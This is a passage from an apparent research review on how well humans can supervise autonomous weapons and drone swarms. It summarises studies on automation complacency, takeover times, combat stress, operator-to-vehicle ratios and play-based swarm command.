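- The operators themselves reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty as automation increased.

The reply is persuasive about the awareness test, because someone can know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. After the first scenario, the crews probably also expected a valve to stay open, because one did in every scenario.

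The point about the valve is weaker for weapons. A weapon's software can work as designed while a faulty radar feeds it wrong positions, and a supervisor has to deal with that as well. But the nuclear crews worked through a checklist with the software's help, which kept them busy with the plant, while an air defence crew in automatic mode has much less to do. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that professionals can stay in the loop when they have an active part in the task, but this is weak evidence about people whose job is to watch.

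Experienced professionals sometimes lose track. In 2019, Gawron documented 26 accidents and incidents involving aircraft automation, and the crews had this kind of problem in 58% of them. The list includes only flights where something went wrong, so it can't show how often pilots lose track on ordinary flights. Wickens and colleagues say the size of the effect in real work is still an open question.

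### Takeover times, from cars to weapons

In a typical experiment on automated driving, the car drives itself until it reaches a situation it can't handle and sounds an alarm. Researchers measure takeover time, the number of seconds between the alarm and the driver's first steering or braking. Some drivers are watching the road when the alarm sounds and others are not. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes conflicting results on how automation affects where drivers look. In some studies, drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on. Experiments by Clark and by Sethumadhavan found that people's situation awareness before an automation problem was related to how quickly they took over.

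Takeover times measured in driving simulators are closer to the minimum for a weapons supervisor than to a typical value, because they leave out most of what the supervisor has to do. An alarm alerts the driver, so noticing the problem takes almost no time. The driver can also see the road directly and has steered and braked for years. The supervisor of a weapon that has picked the wrong target may get no alarm, and has to judge a person's identity from only what the software displays.

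The timing of a supervisor's glances can matter more than how quickly they respond. Suppose a weapon attacks 30 seconds after choosing a target, the time operators in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment had to veto a shot. Suppose also that the supervisor needs 15 seconds after looking at the weapon to understand an error and stop the attack. If an alarm sounds as soon as the weapon chooses the wrong target, they have 15 seconds to spare. If no alarm sounds and they glance at each weapon once every 50 seconds, they succeed only if the next glance comes within the first 15 seconds, a chance of 15 in 50, or 30%.

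| Change to the example | Chance of stopping the error |
|---|---|
| None | 30% |
| Supervisor needs 7.5 seconds instead of 15 | 45% |
| Supervisor glances every 25 seconds instead of 50 | 60% |

In this example, looking twice as often, for instance because the supervisor has half as many weapons to watch, helps more than reacting twice as fast. All the times are illustrative, and the example assumes that one glance always reveals the error. With a window of 15 seconds or less, as in a late stage of missile defence, this supervisor would almost never succeed, however often they looked.

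Driving experiments also cover a narrow range of failures. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies and found that most tested a car that changed its behaviour unexpectedly. Only two involved failures that arise when parts of a system work badly together, such as software acting on wrong sensor data. An attack on a friendly aircraft because of a bad radar track is a failure of this second kind.

### Keeping the supervisor involved

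The most direct remedy is to leave some of the work to the person. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. The 2014 meta-analysis calculated that the degree of automation in this experiment made almost no difference to performance after a breakdown (a correlation of 0.03), while higher automation went with better awareness and more reported workload. Onnasch and colleagues doubted that there is a safe middle level, because each step up seemed to add some risk. They advised keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever recovery from a failure is a serious concern.

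In *Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human machine system performance* (2014), people doing a weapon-release task responded faster to what they were monitoring when they kept the final release themselves than when automation did everything. This supports keeping a person in the loop. Cowen and Williams similarly recommend that operators consent to each action instead of vetoing only the ones they object to, though their essay offers no data. They make an exception when there is almost no time to act, which would cover much of missile defence. Consent keeps supervisors involved only if they examine what they approve.

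Another approach is to return to manual control from time to time. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a thesis at Texas Tech University, combined different levels of automation with alternating periods of manual and automatic control. An air defence crew could do something similar in quiet hours by identifying tracks with the software's labels hidden, then comparing their answers with the software's. This would maintain their skill and might reveal where the software tends to make mistakes. Someone else would have to watch the labelled display during the exercise.

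Adaptive automation changes the division of work during the task, according to the situation or the person's performance or state. The air traffic control systems that responded to brain activity were of this type. Such a system can give a bored supervisor more to do, which suits a quiet watch. It takes work away from an overloaded one, so the weapon would make more decisions alone during the heaviest fighting, when the supervisor would know least about them. Each change is also a small takeover, and the operator has to know that it has happened.

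Cowen and Williams propose a gradual handover, which they call graceful degradation. The automation would alert the operator that it is compensating for a problem and hand back work in stages before it reaches its limit. The operator of the boat would learn that the engine was working unusually hard long before the boat drifted. An air defence computer could pass doubtful tracks to the crew and keep engaging the clear ones. But a gradual handover, like the warning tone for low-confidence objects, would not catch errors that the software makes with high confidence.

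Training may help with such errors. People often miss the first failure of a machine they have come to rely on, and do better with later ones. None of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis let people experience failures in training before the test. Crews could first experience the system confidently mislabelling an object during a simulator exercise, without being warned that the exercise included such an error. Like planted test cases, these failures would have to vary.

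## Experiments on combat stress and time pressure

Soldiers in a training simulator know that nobody is firing at them. In combat, an air defence crew may have seconds to decide about missiles heading for its own position. This can cause acute stress, a short-lived reaction to a situation that a person feels they may not be able to cope with. Chronic stress and trauma, which build up over months of service, are a separate problem.

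Danger and time pressure usually occur together in combat, but researchers can separate them by adding a threat while keeping the pace of a task the same, or by speeding up a task that involves no danger. The distinction matters for a supervisor far from the fighting, who is out of danger but still has limited time to act.

### Attention, working memory and the search for alternatives

In a meta-analysis, Shields and colleagues found that acute stress impaired working memory (the ability to hold information in mind and use it) and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or ways of thinking). An air defence officer needs working memory to remember that a track was descending a few seconds ago, and cognitive flexibility to stop treating the track as a missile when new information suggests it is an airliner.

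In the meta-analysis by Shields and colleagues, stress seemed to make people worse at ignoring irrelevant information but better at holding back a habitual response. Dang (2017), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, objected that this conclusion might be misleading because some of the tests had been put in the wrong category. Shields (2017), in *Response*, answered that the categories came from earlier research. If the result is right, a supervisor who approves almost every attack out of habit might be more likely to pause under stress, but experiments with police officers suggest the opposite.

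The finding on flexibility isn't uniform either, since *Acute stress imparts a transient benefit to task-switching* reports a brief improvement.

Stress may also cut short the search for alternatives. *Balancing Automatic-Controlled Behaviors and Emotional-Salience States* describes another meta-analysis, of decisions made under uncertainty, in which stress had a significant effect only where seeking more reward and taking more risk was a disadvantage. One proposed explanation is that stressed people pursue immediate rewards and neglect possible losses. Another is that they decide unsystematically, without considering all the options.

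### Soldiers in simulated combat and captivity

Military training can put people under much more stress than a laboratory can. In *The fog of war*, Lieberman and colleagues (2005) gave the same computer tests to two groups during exercises that imitated the stress of combat. One group was US Army Ranger officers with an average of nine years of service, and the other was mostly enlisted trainees with about three years of service who were trying to qualify for the Navy SEALs. Both groups did much worse than they had earlier on everything tested, including reaction time, vigilance, memory and logical reasoning. Lieberman and colleagues judged the decline to be greater than alcohol intoxication typically causes.

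Fear can't explain all of this, because combat exercises also exhaust people. A US military paper on fatigue, *COMPREHENSIVE FATIGUE MGMT IP*, cites Lieberman's work as evidence about sleep loss. It also claims that soldiers' "ability to identify and shoot the enemy decreased by 220%" after a three-day exercise. An ability can't fall by more than 100%, and the tests in *The fog of war* were done on computers, so the figure may be an increase in errors on one of those tests.

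Morgan, Doran and colleagues (2006), in *Stress-Induced Deficits in Working Memory and Visuo-Constructive Abilities in Special Operations Soldiers*, randomly assigned 184 soldiers at a survival school to be tested before, during or after the stressful part of the course. The soldiers copied a complicated line drawing and then reproduced it from memory. Those tested before or after the stress performed normally, while those tested during it did significantly worse at both tasks and copied the drawing piece by piece. If stress affects weapons supervisors similarly, they might see each track on the screen but fail to recognise that several form a flight of friendly aircraft.

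*High intensity stress elicits robust cortisol increases* (2010) reports a smaller experiment with 27 candidates for the Belgian special forces. Researchers randomly assigned 13 to a very strenuous mock captivity and 14 to a control group. Immediately afterwards, the captives did worse on the same drawing test and at repeating strings of digits, a task similar to an officer remembering a track number. Captives whose cortisol, a stress hormone, rose more tended to do worse on the drawing. Morgan's soldiers had recovered by their later test, but the Belgian result suggests that a crew may still have trouble thinking clearly right after an attack.

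### Anxious police officers and the decision to shoot

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans, in *Shoot or don't shoot?* (2012), varied the danger but not the pace of the task. They showed 36 police officers life-size videos of suspects who suddenly appeared and either fired a gun or surrendered with empty hands. In one condition, a cannon fired small plastic bullets at the officers' legs when a suspect fired. In the other, the researchers switched the cannon off and told the officers it was off.

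The summary *The Anxiety Bias* reports that the officers averaged about 15 years of service and completed 48 trials in each condition. The cannon hit each officer five to seven times.

| | Cannon off | Cannon on |
|---|---|---|
| Surrendering suspects shot | about 12% | about 18% |
| Time to shoot an armed suspect | 0.493 seconds | 0.467 seconds |

Anxious officers shot faster by about half a standard deviation, a medium-sized effect. Wrongful shots came about 0.1 seconds sooner than correct ones, so the officers probably fired before they could have seen whether the suspect had a gun. Twenty officers wore eye trackers, which showed that they looked in almost the same places when they were anxious. Nieuwenhuys and colleagues concluded that anxious officers relied more on what they expected to see.

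For a supervisor on the loop, letting an attack proceed is the equivalent of shooting. A similar bias would make a frightened crew demand stronger evidence than a calm crew before stopping an attack, even if both looked at the same information. The experiment may understate the effect, because the cannon was much less frightening than a real gunfight and the officers were less anxious by temperament than most people.

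Practice under threat can improve some skills. In *Training with anxiety*, Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011) had 27 police officers shoot at an opponent who sometimes fired back with soap cartridges. Being shot at made all of them less accurate at first, but those who then practised under fire no longer lost accuracy when shot at. The study tested aim, however, and a weapons supervisor needs better judgement about whether to shoot.

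### The US Navy's TADMUS programme

The US Navy started its Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Researchers studied teams from the combat information center, the room from which officers direct a ship's defence. They focused on the commanding officer and the tactical action officer, who together assess threats and choose the response.

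The scenarios created stress by presenting many ambiguous aircraft and leaving little time for each. Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, give an example from the Persian Gulf. The rules required a crew to check that an approaching aircraft had left its own territorial airspace before warning it, but by then the aircraft might be close enough to fire.

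Experienced officers made basic memory errors in these scenarios, according to *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996). The officers recalled track 7003 as 7033, remembered a climbing aircraft as descending, or credited an action to the wrong track. Some kept their first assessment of a threat regardless of what they learned later. *Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) reports that most of the documented errors were omissions, such as failing to take defensive measures.

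The Navy's researchers built a display to relieve these problems. It plotted each aircraft's past height and range, so officers didn't have to remember them, and showed which actions were due and when. Another panel listed the evidence for and against the current assessment of an aircraft, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. For example, judging an aircraft to be a threat might mean assuming it carried a weapon.

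Morrison and colleagues tested an early version of the display with eight expert teams, each of which did two scenarios with it and two without. Teams using the display needed significantly fewer messages to clarify the situation, identified more of the critical aircraft early, and took more defensive actions against imminent threats. The test couldn't show which panels helped. It is also only indirect evidence about preventing mistaken attacks, because a team can defend itself more actively without getting better at recognising an airliner.

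The programme's final experiment combined the display with training. Johnston, Fiore and colleagues compared eight six-person teams that had both with eight that had neither (*Application of Cognitive Load Theory to Developing a Measure of Team Decision*, 2002). The 96 participants were naval officers with nearly ten years of service on average. The training included a two-and-a-half-hour computer course on decision-making, lessons in teamwork, and practice scenarios that the teams reviewed afterwards. A rater who hadn't been told which teams had the display and training then scored every team's teamwork.

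| Teamwork skill | Advantage of the trained teams, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Exchanging information | 2.0 |
| Communicating clearly | 1.6 |
| Leadership and initiative | 1.3 |
| Supporting one another | 0.9 (not statistically significant) |

These effect sizes follow from the published test statistics. They are very large, but the training taught the same behaviours the rater scored, and the researchers couldn't assign teams at random.

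Johnston and colleagues also wanted to know whether teams performed better for the effort they put in. They calculated an efficiency score for each officer:

E = (z_P − z_W) / √2

Here z_P is the team's performance and z_W is the officer's reported workload, both measured in standard deviations from the average. The two officers who used the display averaged 0.20, compared with −0.32 for their counterparts in the other teams. This gap is equivalent to performing about 0.7 standard deviations better with the same workload. The other four members of each team showed no measurable gain. The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears, because the analysis treated these two groups within each team as independent even though they shared a performance score.

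Most of the gain came from correct actions that the teams took late, while on-time actions showed almost no difference. Johnston and colleagues interpreted this as more deliberate work. That would help a crew deciding whether to warn an aircraft, but it would be little use to a crew that has to halt an interceptor before it hits.

The final experiment left out most of what the programme had developed for managing stress. The full training would have taken 12 and a half hours, so Johnston, Paris and Smith gave priority to decision-making and teamwork. The experiment shows that training and displays together can help people under pressure, but not how much harm the pressure did, because every team faced demanding scenarios.

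### When experts can rely on recognition

The TADMUS officers seldom compared several explanations or plans. Morrison and colleagues report that in 87% of the information exchanges used to assess a situation, the officers matched it to something they had seen before. In 94% of their choices of action, the officers recognised which tactic the rules of engagement prescribed.

Experts can decide quickly and well by recognizing a familiar type of situation and using a response they already know, which the psychologist Gary Klein calls recognition-primed decision-making. Hutchins and colleagues, drawing on his work, consider it highly efficient for decisions that take between several seconds and two minutes. It may also partly protect experts from the effects of stress, since people who don't need to search through alternatives lose less when stress cuts the search short.

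Training can improve recognition, sometimes quickly. In Martaindale (2021), some of the 87 participants practiced spotting weapons for 20 minutes, then made a third as many decision errors as the control group in a use-of-force scenario. Guns look much the same from one encounter to the next, and a trainer can immediately tell learners whether they were right.

Supervisors of autonomous weapons have fewer chances to learn this way. Experts can rely on recognition only if situations that look alike usually turn out alike and they have learned how earlier ones ended. An officer may know how airliners fly from watching thousands of them, but have rarely seen the software label one as a missile. A software update can also change the kinds of mistakes the machine makes, so experience with the old version may mislead the officer.

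The software's label is a further problem because it steers the officer toward one familiar type of target. An officer who accepts a wrong label may quickly and confidently use the correct tactic for a missile against an airliner. The TADMUS panel that listed contrary evidence was meant to prevent this, but it takes time to read. The software would help most by highlighting the fact that fits its label worst, such as an aircraft climbing when an attacker would be expected to dive.

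### Whether distance protects a remote supervisor

Some supervisors work close to the fighting. A Patriot crew often defends the area it occupies, and an operator of loitering munitions may be within range of enemy drones. The results from soldiers and police officers are directly relevant to them.

A supervisor in a distant control room should be free of the fear of being hit, and probably of some of the bias towards shooting. In *Effects of threat on police officers' shooting behavior*, officers faced a suspect who approached with either a plastic knife or a more threatening electrical one. They shot earlier when the suspect had the electrical knife, but when they only said at what point they would shoot, the type of knife made no difference. Pressing a button at a console may be more like saying when to shoot than like shooting, although it launches a real attack.

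Distance from danger doesn't remove the effects of time pressure. The TADMUS officers were safe in a simulator and still mixed up tracks and held on to their first impressions. Physical signs of stress don't require danger either. Starcke, Wiesen and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Acute Laboratory Stress on Executive Functions*, had 20 people do a paced addition task on a computer while another 20 rested. The people doing the task had faster heart rates and reported more stress.

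Remote supervisors may also fear for other people. If an operator watches a missile approach a base full of colleagues, hesitating could get them killed, and mistakenly firing at a friendly aircraft could also kill people. The cannon experiment can't show how strongly this kind of fear affects judgement, because the officers were protecting only themselves.

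## Simulator studies of one operator and many vehicles

A supervisor who is out of danger may still have too many weapons to watch. The capacity models described earlier predict the limit, and researchers use simulators to test it on people at realistic control stations. Their estimates range from one vehicle per operator to more than a dozen.

### One pilot with one drone or two

In the early 2000s, the US Army used one person to fly a reconnaissance drone and another to search for targets with its camera. It planned to have one operator do both jobs and control several vehicles. *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment* (Wickens, Dixon and Chang, 2003) tested how well 36 student pilots could do this in a simulator. Each pilot flew one mission with a single drone and another with two at once.

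Each drone flew to ten assigned targets, where the pilot zoomed in and answered a question, such as how many tanks stood beside a building. On the way, the pilot had to look for camouflaged targets, one on each leg of the route, and watch four gauges for faults. A third of the pilots did everything by hand and eye, another third heard their flight instructions and an alarm for each fault, and the rest had an autopilot.

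| | Hidden targets found, one drone | Hidden targets found, two drones | Faults found, one drone | Faults found, two drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand and eye | 57% | 40% | 85% | 73% |
| Spoken instructions and alarms | 45% | 28% | 92% | 98% |
| Autopilot | 92% | 79% | 93% | 83% |

Pilots flew to the assigned targets as accurately with two drones as with one, and their reports on those targets were not significantly slower or less accurate. They seem to have maintained this performance by letting the search for hidden targets suffer. A weapon's mistake resembles a hidden target more than an assigned one, because nobody tells the supervisor where to look for it. Alarms solved the problem of faults, but only because the computer could detect when a gauge had left its normal range.

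With the autopilot, pilots found more hidden targets with two drones than other pilots found with one drone flown by hand. Whether two drones are too many depends on whether a commander cares more about targets found or targets missed. With one target on each of a drone's ten legs, a pilot with one drone on autopilot found about nine of ten targets, and a pilot with two found about 16 of 20. For reconnaissance, the second drone is well worth having. If the hidden targets were a weapon's errors, however, the supervisor would miss about four instead of one. Only one of those three extra misses would come from having twice as many errors to catch, and the other two would come from catching a smaller share of them.

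### Experienced operators with three drones or more

Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, ran four small studies with experienced military operators. In one, ten operators each had three drones and had to guard a building with several entrances, track a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. The scenarios lasted only four minutes, but seven of the ten gave up before the end.

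Porat and colleagues found that one person could manage three drones when all of them watched the same building. Eight operators worked either alone or in teams of three. Those working alone had software that could move a camera through a pattern or make one drone follow another. They missed 3% of the vehicles entering or leaving, compared with 1% for the teams, which had no such software. With four drones, people working alone felt lost, and some ignored the fourth drone entirely.

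The same researchers also asked how many drones one person could watch for technical faults. Five operators started with a paper checklist and five drones. Each check took five minutes, and within an hour the operators found the work exhausting. When software marked abnormal readings and showed all the drones at once, operators noticed most faults in about five seconds. Porat and colleagues concluded that one person could supervise up to 15 drones this way. In one version of the display, operators reported feeling that they were losing control when a 17th drone was added.

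Noticing a fault is easier than finding its cause, which took the operators 13 minutes on average. With a graph of past readings, they found the cause in under five minutes in 95% of cases. But they then spent more time investigating and could supervise only ten drones. If a supervisor also has to understand what went wrong, an estimate based only on noticing faults will therefore overstate how many weapons they can supervise.

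The type of work can also matter more than the number of vehicles. Three soldiers missed 4% of obstacles when they watched camera images from five slow ground robots, and 6% when they drove a single robot while watching its cameras. Three people are too few to measure the difference precisely, but Porat and colleagues also found that driving while watching roughly tripled the time needed to spot a hazard on the fence.

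### Missiles and munitions that navigate by themselves

*Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, 2007) lists the largest number of vehicles that operators controlled effectively in each of a set of earlier simulator studies. In work by Ruff and colleagues, operators controlled up to four vehicles effectively when a computer proposed actions and the operator approved them. They found that this gave better results than manual control or a system in which the computer acted unless the operator vetoed the action.

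Dunlap tested four, six and eight combat drones and settled on four for the final design. His operators were formally in the loop for every attack, but they grew used to approving the drones' proposals, which were usually right. In one experiment, they destroyed more non-targets when the level of automation was higher.

The largest number came from the Tactical Tomahawk, the cruise missile also used in the chat experiment. Earlier versions flew to a fixed target without further instructions. *The tactical Tomahawk conundrum* explains that redirecting missiles in flight required human control where none had existed, so designers had no experienced controllers to study. Cummings and Guerlain tested operators with 8, 12 and 16 missiles, and Cummings, Bruni and colleagues put the most one person could control at 12.

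The table lists these studies by the number of vehicles per person. When researchers tested several numbers, the table gives the largest they considered workable, unless the results column says otherwise.

| Study | People and task | Automation | Vehicles per person | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wickens and colleagues | 36 student pilots on reconnaissance | Autopilot for a third of the pilots | 1 or 2 | Autopilot group found 92% of hidden targets with one drone and 79% with two |
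| Porat and colleagues | 10 experienced operators with three separate jobs | Drones navigated largely by themselves | 3 | Seven operators gave up |
| Porat and colleagues | 8 experienced operators watching one building, alone or in threes | Camera aids for those working alone | 3 | Missed 3% of vehicle movements alone and 1% in teams |
| Ruff and colleagues | Operators finding targets | Computer proposed, operator approved | 4 | Better than manual control or a right of veto |
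| Dunlap | Operators of combat drones | Drones proposed, operator approved | 4 | Higher automation led to more attacks on objects that weren't targets |
| Cummings and Mitchell, with later modelling | Operators attacking air defences | Drones followed planned routes, with varying computer advice | 5 | A prediction, since everyone in the experiment had four drones |
| Porat and colleagues | 3 experienced soldiers watching ground robots' cameras | None for the watching task | 5 | Missed 4% of obstacles |
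| Lewis and colleagues | Operators setting goals for search munitions | Munitions divided the work among themselves | 8 | The researchers' estimate of effective control |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Operators redirecting missiles | Missiles navigated alone, operator approved new targets | 12 | Effective control, according to the later comparison |
| Porat and colleagues | 5 experienced operators checking for technical faults | Software marked abnormal readings | 15 | Operators noticed most faults in about five seconds |

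### Why the numbers disagree

Cummings, Bruni and colleagues divide control of a drone into three layers. The innermost layer keeps the aircraft flying, the next sets its route, and the outermost sets its task. Nearly all the studies automated basic flight, so the larger differences between them come from the other two layers. In general, operators handled more vehicles when software did more of the navigation and gave more help with decisions.

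The step from about four vehicles to eight or more is harder to explain. Porat and colleagues attribute it to giving operators only a veto. But Cummings, Bruni and colleagues classified the missile study as one in which the operator had to approve decisions about the mission. Only flying and navigation were fully automated. This suggests that designers can raise the number of weapons per person by automating navigation while still requiring approval of each target, though the person may not have time to examine 12 targets properly.

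Operators also have less opportunity to intervene with a missile. It flies fast, cannot return and carries little fuel for waiting, so an operator can do little beyond choosing its goal. The count of 12 may therefore reflect how little supervision each missile received, as well as how much the operator could manage. The number would probably be lower for loitering munitions circling over a town, because a careful supervisor would have much more to look at.

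An operator's performance also depends on how the vehicles' views are related. When three drones flew over one building, operators saw different views of the same scene, so what they learned from one drone helped them understand the others. Porat and colleagues found that a single operator did well when the cameras' views overlapped, because there was no need to coordinate with anyone, but that a team did better when the views were unrelated. They suggested that one operator handle two drones, or briefly three, and supervise up to six where the areas were related.

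Vehicles that depend on each other can also make supervision harder. One drone may need another's image before it can attack, and one bad position report may mislead them all. Lewis and colleagues avoided much of this in their study of eight munitions by assuming that the munitions could, without help, find targets and choose which munition should attack. Those capabilities were not in service when Cummings, Bruni and colleagues wrote.

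Most of the studies gave operators identical vehicles. *An Analysis of Heterogeneity in Futuristic Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Nehme and Cummings, 2007) used a computer model to study mixed teams, and found that the effect of mixing vehicles depended heavily on how busy the mix kept the operator. Replacing some vehicles with others that needed less attention could improve performance, but only if the operator divided attention sensibly. An operator of identical vehicles can deal with requests in the order they arrive, but an operator of a mixed team first has to judge whether a submarine's problem matters more than a drone's, and then switch to a different way of thinking about it.

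The studies also used different standards of adequate performance. According to Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, researchers generally relied on expert observers to judge whether operators performed acceptably. From such judgments, a researcher can tell that an operator coped with eight vehicles, but not how many mistakes the operator would make with nine.

The experiment with student pilots shows how generous such a standard can be. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, relying on a later article by the same three researchers, judged that one pilot could control two drones when either an autopilot or automatic alerts were available. But in the 2003 figures, pilots with spoken alerts and two drones found only 28% of the hidden targets. They handled the faults well, so the judgement makes sense if handling faults is what matters.

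In a later study of drones attacking air defences, Cummings and her colleagues measured performance with a calculated penalty score instead of observers' judgement. The score combined fuel use, missed targets and delays caused by the operator. Performance was best with two to four drones per operator and worsened significantly beyond about five. Smaller groups missed too many targets, while in larger groups the operator's capacity limited performance. Adding a heavy penalty for attacking the wrong target would probably reduce the best number of drones, because each additional drone creates more decisions for the operator to get wrong.

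### Going from four vehicles to ten

The magazine Aerospace America described a study of civil drones by NASA's Langley Research Center and the Florida Institute of Technology. The researchers flew five drones at once, each with its own supervisor, and then ran simulations in which one person monitored several. When they showed operators still images of a control screen with ten vehicles, the operators worried that so much information would take their attention away from the rest of the control station.

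The researchers concluded that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task" and probably require a new display. Operators said they could deal with only one problem at a time and would need automation to do the routine work so that they were free for emergencies. That request is sensible, but operators would then be monitoring routine work they no longer did, which makes it difficult to take over.

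A consultant who heard the findings concluded that more than four aircraft per person would be a problem, but the evidence is too thin to support that. Nobody measured how well people controlled ten vehicles, and comparing four with ten doesn't show what happens in between. Michael Politowicz, a NASA engineer on the project, said that the limit depends on what the operator has to do and may not carry over from one kind of drone to another.

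### When the number of drones changes suddenly

Enemy fire can shrink a swarm within seconds, and reinforcements can double it. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how such changes affect an observer. They showed 34 online participants seven-second clips of coloured drones flying across a map. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants then reported its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

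The 16 people in the first study saw between four and 20 drones, and the number changed by at most two from one clip to the next. Whether the number had gone up or down hardly affected accuracy, but it did affect workload ratings. People tended to rate a swarm as equally or less demanding if it had just grown to that size, and as equally or more demanding if it had just shrunk to it. Hunt and colleagues interpret this as people easing gradually into larger swarms and still feeling some of the earlier effort after a decrease. Another possible explanation is that people gave ratings close to their previous ones.

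The 18 people in the second study saw between eight and 24 drones, with changes of up to 16. When the number changed by eight or more, the differences in workload ratings faded, but differences in accuracy appeared, with people less accurate after an increase and more accurate after a decrease. Hunt and colleagues suggest that a big change shocks people into a mental reset, and some participants did describe panic or surprise. But the researchers had predicted that larger changes would move the workload ratings further from normal, and the ratings moved less.

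For a weapons supervisor, the accuracy result matters more, because the supervisor has to catch errors however hard the work feels. If it holds outside the laboratory, the minutes after reinforcements arrive would be a poor time to rely on one person's vigilance. Hunt and colleagues suggest that designers could add drones in small steps, which would be possible when a commander controls the timing. They also suggest using large changes in the number of drones to clear the lingering effects of earlier effort, but this seems unwise for increases, given the loss of accuracy.

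Hunt and colleagues caution that spotting a vanished drone isn't a realistic mission. A computer could usually report the loss, and a real operator would spend more time assigning tasks and solving unfamiliar problems. Each clip also lasts only seven seconds, so the study cannot show how quickly an operator recovers during an hour-long battle.

### Too little to do

Giving each person fewer vehicles can also cause problems. In Porat's study, two operators sharing two drones over one building described the mission as calm to the point of boredom. Operators who ran both drones alone found it challenging but not overloading, and with the camera aids they performed about as well as the pair.

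Cummings and her colleagues studied boredom in a long simulated mission with a network of unmanned vehicles that needed little attention. Operators spent most of their time distracted. This did not necessarily hurt their performance, but those who stayed focused on the mission did better, especially at tracking targets. Operators with video game experience destroyed fewer hostile targets, so choosing gamers for this job might be a mistake.

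The operators also kept themselves much busier than the mission required, to a similar degree no matter how little they had to do. The busier operators were better at finding and destroying targets, but their interventions made it harder for the automation to track targets. An idle weapons supervisor might likewise adjust a system that was working well. This problem differs from missing an alert, and more frequent prompts to act could make it worse.

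No fixed number of vehicles per operator suits both a quiet watch and an attack. A second operator doing other work nearby would help by taking over some of the weapons, if they could learn the situation quickly enough.

### What simulators leave out

Nobody dies when a participant in a simulator makes a mistake. The student pilots competed for prizes of $10 and $5, which probably made them try harder but can't reproduce responsibility for a killing. If lives were at stake, supervisors might check more carefully and so handle fewer weapons. They might also be afraid to hold back a shot that could save colleagues.

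Most of the experiments also put one person alone at a console, whereas military operators work in crews. In Porat's teams of three, 25% of reports were of vehicles that a colleague had already reported, compared with 8% duplicate reports from people working alone. The teams also took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, instead of three and a half. Reporting a vehicle twice is harmless, but a weapons crew could make the more dangerous mistake of each person assuming that somebody else has checked the target.

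The simulations included little enemy deception. The suspicious vehicle in Porat's tracking task looked like the others but carried a distinctive mark. The camouflaged targets in the student pilots' mission were all the same square shape. A real enemy can hide a launcher in a civilian lorry, or send so many cheap decoys at once that the supervisor can't make all the decisions required.

Participants rarely had to make a legal judgement either. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to cancel an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The student pilots counted tanks and said which side of a building they were on. They did not have to judge whether people lived in the building, or whether destroying two tanks was worth the risk to those people. Such judgements could take several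 minutes, and the longer each decision takes, the fewer weapons one person can supervise.

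## Field exercises with drone swarms

Most operators in the simulator studies handled their vehicles one at a time, and few could manage more than a dozen. Vehicles in a swarm coordinate with one another and take commands as a group, so one order can move 30 drones as easily as three. In an American field exercise in November 2021, one person at a time directed about 90 real robots, and more than 100 when the team added simulated ones. They could do this because software made many of the decisions that an operator would otherwise make for each vehicle. For weapons, it matters a great deal whether the software also chooses the targets.

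### Calling a play

A sports coach can direct a team that has practised a set of plays without telling each player where to run. One short call gives all the players a common goal and some freedom in how they reach it. Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, proposed that people delegate to drones in the same way. A drone play is a predefined group manoeuvre that an operator calls and adjusts, while the drones work out the details.

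Miller and Parasuraman argued that the operator and the machines need a shared model of the work that divides each task into smaller ones. A play for finding a rocket launcher might consist of flying to an area, searching it, identifying vehicles and reporting back. The operator can order the whole play or specify one part of it, such as how high the drones search.

Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe a working system of this kind. The operator, whom they call the swarm commander, wears a virtual reality headset and sees a three-dimensional model of the area. To inspect a building, the commander goes through roughly these steps:

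1. Choose the play. The commander picks "Surveil" from a menu, or points at the building and lets the menu fill in the target.
2. Set the area and limits. The commander accepts the default settings or changes them, for example by drawing the edges of the area to search.
3. Assign vehicles. The commander names individual vehicles or a group, or leaves the choice to the software, which picks suitable ones nearby.
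4. Monitor. Symbols show each vehicle's battery, connection and current task, and sounds announce important events, such as the loss of a vehicle.
5. Revise. If vehicles block one another and can't resolve it themselves, the commander can nudge them, stop them, call them back or start a new play.

Julie Adams, who worked on the system, said in Oregon State University's *How many robots can a single human supervise?* that workload spiked while a commander prepared a play and dropped once they issued it. Assigning vehicles by hand was especially hard, and one commander described it as being "stuck in the mud", with no attention left for anything larger. When the software assigned the vehicles, calling a play for 20 drones took about as much effort as calling one for two.

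On an armed swarm, the commander would use the second step to limit what the drones may attack. Default settings save time, but a commander who accepts them in a hurry may not know what they permit. A mistake at this step also affects every vehicle in the play, not just one as when an operator misdirects a single drone.

In the experiments in *A Flexible Delegation-Type Interface Enhances System Performance in Human Supervision* (2005), people played capture the flag with up to eight simulated robots, using plays, manual control or both. Performance improved when people had a flexible choice of methods. But because the rules of a game don't change, designers can prepare plays for most of what will happen. In combat, there may be no play that fits, and the operator then has to use a poor one or direct the vehicles by hand. Crews may also have trouble learning the plays thoroughly, because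 swarm tactics are still changing. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on a swarm system called RISE, predicts that the system's tactics will remain unstandardised for some time.

### Other ways to command a group

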